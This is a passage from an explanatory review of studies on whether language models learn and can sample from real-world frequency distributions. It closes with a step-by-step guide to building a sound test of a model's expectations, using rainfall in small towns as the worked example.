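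*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and has it work out each draw in several steps of arithmetic. This method had the lowest error in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues trained 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters on requests for random numbers. Errors typically fell by a factor of two to four, including on types of distribution absent from training, though some models got worse at arithmetic.

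Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Usually this method rewards each answer for being correct, but no single draw from a distribution is correct or incorrect. Rewarding a whole group of answers for its proportions doesn't work either, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves every answer with zero. Arabi and colleagues therefore reward each answer according to how rare it is among the others:

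reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 64 answers contains 60 As and 4 Bs. For each A, 59 of the 63 other answers are also A, or 94%, so its reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.94), or about −0.5. For each B, 3 of the 63 other answers are also B, or 5%, so its reward is about +0.5. Training makes A less probable and B more probable until their shares are close to the target.

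The error beyond what chance would produce fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on 100 targets of types that were not in the training data. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on coloured balls in urns and on opinion questions from many countries, with the proportions stated in the prompt. On new prompts of both kinds, the error fell by 80% to 92%. It also fell by 56% to 69% when the prompt left out the proportions and the model had to infer them, for example from the respondent's country. Better sampling could explain that improvement, but the model may also have learned from the training questions how opinions are usually distributed. The training lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 2.1 percentage points.

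This small model was also not very good at describing distributions. It could usually name the type and parameters of a distribution stated in the prompt, but the probabilities it wrote out for individual outcomes were as wrong as its samples. Training such a model to sample according to the probabilities it states would not be enough to make its samples accurate, because those probabilities are unreliable too.

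### Stable descriptions that disagree

Accurate sampling also cannot correct a wrong expectation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (October 2026) asked nine open models to state how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports as a destination, and repeated each request up to 20 times. Each model's most probable destinations soon stopped changing, so its stated distribution was fairly reproducible.

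However, the models' answers differed from each other. Across 20 traveller profiles, the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters gave the same top destination only 30% of the time, and their top-five lists shared at most about one airport on average. Answers differed more between Llama models of different sizes (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.36 to 0.50) than they did within a single model when the traveller or departure airport changed (0.13 to 0.33).

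Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt, which is clearest for the smallest Llama model. But for a single prompt, the divergences between sizes were 0.17 to 0.33 for Llama and 0.14 to 0.28 for Qwen and Mistral, no larger than the effects of changing the prompt. They did not compare any of the distributions with real journeys, so the study can't show which model is closest to the truth. Still, two models that disagree this much can't both be right, even if each gives consistent answers.

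### Which earlier results this changes

The failure to sample undermines negative results based on tallies of single answers from instruction-tuned models. It is another reason GPT-4 could have learned the real sex ratio for rheumatoid arthritis and still made nearly all the patients women. It may also explain errors that a preference for typical patients could not, such as the excess of men among GPT-4's heart failure patients. GPT-4o answered "heads" to 85% of requests for a coin flip, presumably without having learned the wrong odds. A slight general bias towards men could similarly skew the sex ratio of generated patients. That bias may well come from the text, but it would not mean that GPT-4 had learned the wrong rate for heart failure.

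When a model invents survey respondents, their politics can also seem to determine their opinions, even if the model can give the correct percentages for each party. Suppose 60% of one party and 40% of another party of equal size agree with a statement. Party then explains 4% of the variation in answers. If every invented member gives their party's more common answer, party explains all of the variation.

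A model may be able to describe a distribution without being able to sample from it, so low scores based on the probabilities of answer options, as in the question-answering half of the population benchmark, are weak evidence of ignorance. This also weakens the evidence from the chains of guesses that seemed to recover GPT-4's expectations about lifespans and films, because that method required GPT-4 to answer at random in the right proportions.

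Difficulty with sampling doesn't affect the errors found in stated numbers, because stating a number involves no sampling. These errors include the low scores for stated probabilities on the population benchmark, the estimates worth only about five observations, and the intervals that were far too narrow. Results that depend only on the order of a model's answers are also fairly safe, because a model that exaggerates its preference for one answer can still have the answers in the right order. One such result is that small models from 2020 ranked the colours of objects in an order closer to that found in text than to the one people gave.

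Records that a model writes in long batches are an intermediate case. GPT-4.1 had its earlier answers in context as it wrote its health-survey records, as GPT-4o did when it wrote lists of 20, but none of the people in GPT-4.1's records were uninsured. A failure to vary single answers is a less convincing explanation for their absence.

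## How to build a sound test of a model's expectations

A model that samples badly can fail a test of something it has learned. A model can also pass many tests without having learned the distribution. The table shows how researchers built nine of the tests and how a model could pass each one undeservedly.

| Test | Taken as truth | How the model is asked | Scored against | What could fake a pass |
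|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadish and colleagues, learning problems | 28 real datasets | Write tables of examples | Random synthetic tables | Realistically messy numbers with the wrong columns related |
| Zhu and Griffiths, everyday quantities | People's expectations | Chains of guesses | Nothing (comparison by eye) | A preference for round numbers |
| Gurnee and Tegmark, places and dates | Recorded coordinates and dates | A probe on activations | The average place or date | Sorting names by country or century |
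| Liu and colleagues, object colours | People's ratings | Probabilities of colour words | The colour most often mentioned | Recall of explicit statements about colour |
| *Cross-Care*, diseases by group | Survey rates | Probabilities of sentences | Word counts in the training text | A constant preference for one group |
| Zack and colleagues, invented patients | National estimates | One patient at a time | Nothing | A general leaning that happens to suit the disease |
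| Plečko and colleagues, populations | Ten official datasets | Option letters and stated probabilities | Equal shares, or always 0% or 100% | Knowing only the national rate |
| Renda and colleagues, unusual groups | Averages computed from raw data | Stated distributions | Five random observations | Knowing only the overall average |
| Jang and colleagues, sampling | Proportions given in the prompt | Single answers, lists, descriptions | The error expected from chance | Balancing a list instead of drawing at random |

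In several rows, a model could score well by knowing one overall figure or by favouring one answer whatever the question. Such a score would not be evidence that the model has learned how the quantity varies. Psychologists call this a lack of *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 53% of the benchmark papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. At least 27% relied partly on whatever data were easy to get. As an example of such data, Bean and colleagues give questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's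 score doesn't predict how it handles harder numbers.

The steps below use one example, a test of whether a model has learned how much rain falls in small towns in each month. The numbers are invented. The closest large study is about temperature. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked for the average July temperature at 15,395 points on land, ten times each, and compared the answers with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model.

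### Step 1: Fix the question and estimate the error in the records

Each question should have one right answer. "What was the average July rainfall, in millimetres, at this town's weather station from 1991 to 2020?" is better than "How much rain does this town get in July?", because the answer to the second depends on the years and on where in the town one measures. The researcher also has to decide which towns the result should apply to. She could list all of a country's towns that have a weather station and 2,000 to 20,000 inhabitants, then draw 300 at random.

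The temperature study shows why the place matters. GPT-5's typical error was 1.9°C at points below 500 metres but more than 11°C above 2,500 metres, where its answers were far too warm. Kuznetsov and colleagues attributed this to difficulty with altitude, but the prompt gave the name of the nearest town as well as the coordinates, and mountain towns tend to lie in valleys. Air cools by roughly 6.5°C per kilometre of height, so a correct answer for a town 1,000 metres below the grid point would look about 6.5°C too warm.

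The records contain errors of their own. Suppose July rainfall in a town has a standard deviation of 40 mm from year to year, and the station recorded 20 of the 30 Julys. If the gaps are random, the average of the recorded years typically misses the 30-year average by

40/√20 × √(1 − 20/30) ≈ 5 mm

Rain gauges are also imperfect. If two gauges in the same town typically differ by 7 mm and their errors are independent, each is off by about 5 mm. (Comparing them would not reveal any error they share, such as losing rain to the wind.) Together, the two sources of error come to about 7 mm.

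A model that gave the true averages would therefore still miss the records by 7 mm. If a real model misses them by 20 mm, its error relative to the true averages is about √(20² − 7²), or 19 mm, so the records are accurate enough here. They would not be accurate enough to rank two models that miss by 8 mm and 9 mm.

### Step 2: Measure the text as well

The gauges supply the world distribution. The researcher also needs the text distribution, which she can measure for open models whose developers release the training text.

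The search tool infini-gram counts phrases in several such collections, including 4.6 trillion tokens of training text for OLMo-2 32B. It uses a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that start there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. Each look-up halves the part of the list left to search, so about 42 look-ups find the first occurrence and another 42 find the last. The count is the number of entries from the first to the last, including both.

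Searching for exact phrases misses most of what people write about rain, such as "the river was in our kitchen again". Counting pairs of words that occur near each other catches more, but also picks up unrelated pairs. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, checked documents that contained both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", and found that only a fraction could be used to answer the question about that fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that it is hard to estimate how common a fact is in a modern training collection, even with full access to it.

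Rough counts can still make a useful baseline. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, answered 719 multiple-choice questions about diagnoses using little more than counts. GPT-4o picked out five symptoms or other details, x₁ to x₅, from each question. A program then scored each disease d by

score(d) = Σᵢ log C(d, xᵢ) − (k − 1) log C(d)

where C(d) is how often the text mentions the disease, C(d, xᵢ) is how often it mentions the disease within 1,000 tokens of the symptom, and k is the number of symptoms. Suppose a text mentions disease A 1,000 times, 100 of them near "fever" and 100 near "rash". It mentions disease B 10,000 times, 500 of them near "fever" and 100 near "rash". A scores log(100 × 100 / 1,000), or log 10, and B scores log(500 × 100 / 10,000), or log 5. The program chooses A, although the text mentions B ten times as often.

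With counts from the training text of OLMo 7B, this method answered 46.7% of the questions correctly, against 44.1% for the model itself and 20% for guessing. The method and the model were both right on only 24.8% of the questions, not much more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that a model works by counting too, and the rainfall test should check whether the model and the counts give wrong answers for the same towns.

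A model may also fail to match the text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) measured how closely the Pythia models' next-word probabilities matched the frequencies in their training text, across short, long, rare and common openings. For 20% of the openings, the total variation distance between model and text was below 0.006. Many of the closest matches were boilerplate with only one possible continuation.

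Some of the worst matches were openings that occurred only once or twice, for which the count is a poor estimate. Others were common openings with many possible continuations. Among common openings, the mismatch grew with the uncertainty of the next word, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the largest model. Sentences about rainfall have this uncertainty too, because many different figures could come next. So if a model's answers differ from the counts, it may have learned something better than the counts or it may have learned the text badly, and we need to compare its answers with the rain gauge records to find out which.

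The most informative towns are those where patterns in the text don't match the world. For example, a dry town with one famous flood may appear near "flood" more often than a town where it drizzles all year. The researcher should choose these towns using one half of the training text and count again in the other half, because some mismatches will arise only by chance. She should also report the results separately from those for the random sample of 300 towns. A set of 60 mismatched towns can show whether the model follows the text or the world, but its usual accuracy has to be measured on the random sample.

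### Step 3: Guard against contamination

Weather services publish tables of monthly averages, so a model may have memorized the answers. None of the three main safeguards against this fully rules it out.

One approach is to compute a quantity that probably nobody has published, as Renda and colleagues did. For example, a researcher could use daily records to find how often July had less than 20 mm of rain after a June with more than 100 mm. A model can't recall that figure if it was never in print. But if June's rain is only weakly related to July's, the answer will be close to the overall share of dry Julys, which may well be in print. The test should therefore include the overall share as a baseline.

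Another safeguard is to use data newer than the training text. If that text ends in January 2026, it can't contain the rainfall of July 2026. The researcher must turn off web search and leave some margin after the stated cutoff date, which can be imprecise. The model then can't recall the answer, but it can still predict very well if it remembers the published average for 1991–2020. A single month is also a noisy standard. With a standard deviation of 40 mm, even a prediction equal to the true average would typically miss by about 40 mm, and one wet July could raise the figures in all 300 towns at once.

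The researcher can also check for verbatim recall. She gives the model the start of a published row, with the town's name and the rainfall from January to May, and asks it to continue. Suppose someone who knows the climate well could narrow each remaining month to ten equally likely whole numbers. The chance of guessing all seven correctly would be one in ten million, so an exact continuation is strong evidence that the model memorized the row. A failure is much weaker evidence that it hasn't seen the figures, because it may have learned them in inches or from a sentence in a travel guide, or it may need a different prompt to reproduce the table. For an open model, she can also search the training text for the row.

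Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private to protect later tests. They also suggest adding a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the test and remove it from their training text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a filter that keeps evaluation data out of one stage of training, but a filter for test questions might not remove an ordinary rainfall table.

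### Step 4: Ask in several ways, and often enough

The researcher can ask the model for the average rainfall, for the percentage of Julys with less than 20 mm, for a list of 30 plausible July totals, or for a single July total in each of many separate conversations. Comparing the answers helps distinguish a wrong expectation from trouble with sampling.

The test should also include changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as reordering the options. When the model chooses between ranges of rainfall, half the prompts should list them from low to high and half from high to low. When it chooses the wetter of two towns, each pair should appear in both orders. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found that when the smaller OLMo-2 models were asked which of two countries was larger, they mostly chose based on the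 order of the names.

If a share p of a model's answers are "dry", the 95% margin after n separate calls is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true share is 50%, 100 calls give a margin of error of plus or minus 10 percentage points, and 2,500 calls reduce it to 2 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many calls.

These margins cover only the chance variation in answers to one prompt. Suppose changing the wording typically moves the model's true share by 8 points. With 2,500 calls and a single wording, the standard error is √(8² + 1²), or 8.1 points, almost all of it from the wording. With the same number of calls split across 25 wordings, 100 each, it is √(8²/25 + 1²), or 1.9 points. A researcher who can make only a limited number of calls should therefore add wordings before adding repetitions.

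### Step 5: Score the parts separately

A single error figure mixes several kinds of mistake. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the true averages across towns, let m̂ and ŝ be the same for the model's answers, and let r be the correlation between the two. Then

average squared error = (m̂ − m)² + (ŝ − s)² + 2ŝs(1 − r)

The terms measure errors of level, of spread and, roughly, of ordering. Suppose the towns' July rainfall has a mean of 70 mm and a standard deviation of 30 mm:

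| Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation | Level | Spread | Ordering | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 mm | 15 mm | 0.80 | 100 | 225 | 180 | 22 mm |
| Model B | 100 mm | 30 mm | 0.95 | 900 | 0 | 90 | 31 mm |
| 70 mm for every town | 70 mm | 0 mm | undefined | 0 | 900 | 0 | 30 mm |

Model B scores worse than a baseline that always answers with the average, but it has learned far more than Model A about which towns are wet. Subtracting 30 mm from all its answers would make it the best of the three. Someone planning a reservoir would care about the rainfall amounts, but the ranking of towns matters more for testing whether models learn geography from text.

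The opposite pattern occurred when Kuznetsov and colleagues asked how much July temperatures had risen between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's average answer was 0.96°C, close to the real average of 1.05°C, but its answers for individual places were almost uncorrelated with how much each place had warmed.

The spread in July rainfall across towns is also different from the spread across years within one town. A model might get every town's average right and still expect each July to be nearly average. Asking the model what share of a town's Julys are very dry tests this.

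*Dependence* between variables needs its own score. A model could correctly estimate each town's yearly average and each month's national average but fail to reflect that rain on the coast falls mainly in winter. Suppose a coastal town averages 80 mm a month, the national average for July is 60 mm, and the average over all towns and months is 70 mm. If the effects of town and month simply add, the town's July rainfall should be 80 + 60 − 70 = 70 mm. If the records show 20 mm, the remainder is −50 mm. Correlating the remainders calculated from the model's estimates with those from the records shows whether the model has learned how seasonal rainfall differs between places.

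Baselines should include the national average for each month, the figure for the nearest large city, and a formula fitted to other towns using their latitude, altitude and distance from the sea. Kuznetsov and colleagues report no such baseline, which makes GPT-5's typical error of 3.5°C hard to judge, since latitude and altitude alone might predict July temperatures fairly well. They did find that leaving out the names of the country, region and town raised the error by 27% on average. Models seem to rely on what they associate with names, so they could easily give a small town the climate of a famous neighbour.

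A test that uses the model's probabilities must also add up the probabilities of all the wrong answers. Suppose half the statements about a town in the training text give the right figure, 62 mm, and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong figures. A model that merely matches the text gives 62 mm a probability of 50% and each wrong figure 5%. Comparing 62 mm with one wrong figure at a time would wrongly suggest that the model favors the truth, because the wrong figures together also have a probability of 50%.

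Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this effect in small models trained on mathematical problems, each with one correct and one randomly wrong solution. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one from the training text in 87.4% of pairs. When Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the possible wrong solutions, the correct one had 59.0% of the total, whereas a model that only matches frequencies would give it 50%.

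Finally, the comparison between models needs a margin of error. Neighbouring towns have similar weather, so 300 towns provide less information than 300 independent observations. Recalculating the scores many times, each time with a random sample of regions rather than individual towns, gives a margin that accounts for this.

### Step 6: Change the text and train again

If a model calls a dry town wet, and its training text mentions floods there, those mentions may not be the cause of the error. To find out, researchers have to change the text and train a model on the changed version. This is too expensive for the largest models, so most such studies use small ones.

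Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but the training text mentions France more. Choosing the more frequent name is still a fair strategy, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more (the correlation between log area and log mentions is 0.62). At each stage of training, Chan and colleagues tested which of these best predicted the model's choices: how often each name had occurred so far, its position in the question, or the country's true area.

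At first the models chose the more frequent name. This tendency peaked after 200 training steps and had faded by 1,000. Next they chose by position. They learned to choose by area only if the researchers had added enough sentences that compared countries directly. When these sentences made up 0.01% of the text, the models never learned to choose by area. At 0.1% they learned to after about 2,500 steps, and at 1% within the first 1,000.

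Chan and colleagues then selected passages so that all countries occurred about equally often. The early preference for frequent names became much weaker, and the right method emerged sooner. This is good evidence that uneven frequencies caused the preference, but it isn't perfect, because choosing different passages also changes their subjects. Chan and colleagues give the example of replacing text about American politics with text about tropical fruit in Madagascar.

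OLMo-2 models trained on ordinary text went through the same phases in the same order. On the question about area, the models with 13 and 32 billion parameters eventually learned to choose correctly, while those with 1 and 7 billion did not. Even late in training, the small models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

Nadkarni and colleagues made more targeted changes. They took partly trained OLMo 2 models, edited the next portion of the training text and repeated that part of the training. For facts that a model had originally learned during that portion, they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of the fact. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either half removed the learning completely, but required replacing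 17% to 44% of the documents. So the models had learned the facts partly from documents that didn't mention both halves, or from earlier text.

Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, which suggests that the edits had not simply damaged the models. Nadkarni and colleagues also found that repeating identical training gave slightly different results. Because a single pair of models could therefore differ by chance, they ran each version of this experiment five times.

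The direction of a change in frequency can matter as well as its size. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports an experiment that further trained GPT-2 on sentences with verbs that allow two word orders, one more usual than the other. Tripling the frequency of the usual order strengthened the model's preference for it by 0.73 on the study's scale, but tripling the unusual order weakened that preference by only 0.29. A control condition changed the preference by 0.03. GPT-2 had already been trained on English, so the result may not hold for a model trained from scratch.

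In Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, correct solutions generally had no advantage when the wrong solutions all followed one consistent rule, though one kind of consistent error was an exception. The 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solutions 48.8% of the probability. Reporting bias is also consistent, since writers tend to leave out the same ordinary things. If the result carries over to descriptions of the world, training will not remove this bias unless the text contains other evidence.

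The rainfall version could use an invented island, so that the model can't rely on what it has read elsewhere. *The Future of Facts* uses invented names for this purpose, such as "Blue Striped Axzazari" for a disease. Suppose 30% of months on the island are wet, and its newspapers are ten times as likely to mention a wet month's weather as a dry month's. Then wet months make up 3 / (3 + 0.7), or 81%, of the mentions.

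The researcher trains several copies of a small model on each of three collections of text. The first reports all months equally often, the second uses the uneven reporting, and the third adds indirect clues to it, such as what farmers grow and how often they water it. If models trained on the uneven reports alone give 81% as the share of wet months, they have learned the text distribution. If adding the clues lowers that figure towards 30%, the models have used them to correct the bias.

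### From text to distribution in one step

Training requires a model to combine evidence scattered across many documents, store it and produce it later. A simpler test puts all the evidence in the prompt. *Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Text2DistBench, a benchmark of this kind.

One test used 50 YouTube comments about each of ten films and ten pieces of music released between July and October 2025, at least six months after the tested models' training text ended. Three language models labelled each comment as positive or negative and by topic, such as acting or story. The tested models then read the comments without the labels and answered 540 questions, estimating the share of each kind of comment and naming the most and second most common kinds.

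The table gives the average total variation distance between the estimated and actual shares. For example, "overall" refers to the share of all comments that are positive, "within a group" refers to the share of comments about acting that are positive, and "combinations" refers to the share of all comments that are both about acting and positive.

| Model | Overall | Within a group | Combinations |
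|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Equal shares | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

The better models could therefore read frequencies from ordinary text quite accurately. They did worse at naming the second most common combination, where GPT-5.1 was right 56% of the time. With only 50 comments and eight combinations, a single comment may decide which combination is second.

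Equal shares are a weak baseline here too. All the models still beat this baseline when Guo and colleagues removed the comments and left only basic information about the film or music. The models' predictions may have reflected a general expectation, for instance that most comments under a music video are positive. Adding the comments improved the results further, and this improvement is a better measure of what a model gets from reading them.

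The labels could also favour some models. Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average estimates, and the three labellers were Grok 4 Fast itself and smaller relatives of the other two. The advantage is probably small, because people who checked all 1,000 comments agreed with 95% of the labels.

A model can work out a rate much more easily from 50 comments read at once than from cases scattered through its training data. When Plečko and colleagues trained two small models on thousands of life stories, neither learned reliable rates. For the rainfall test, a researcher could give the model 50 diary entries from a small town and ask on what share of the days it rained. If the model answers correctly with the diaries but is far off without them, it can work out a frequency from text, so its error without the diaries must come from what the training text contained or from what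 the model stored and could recall.
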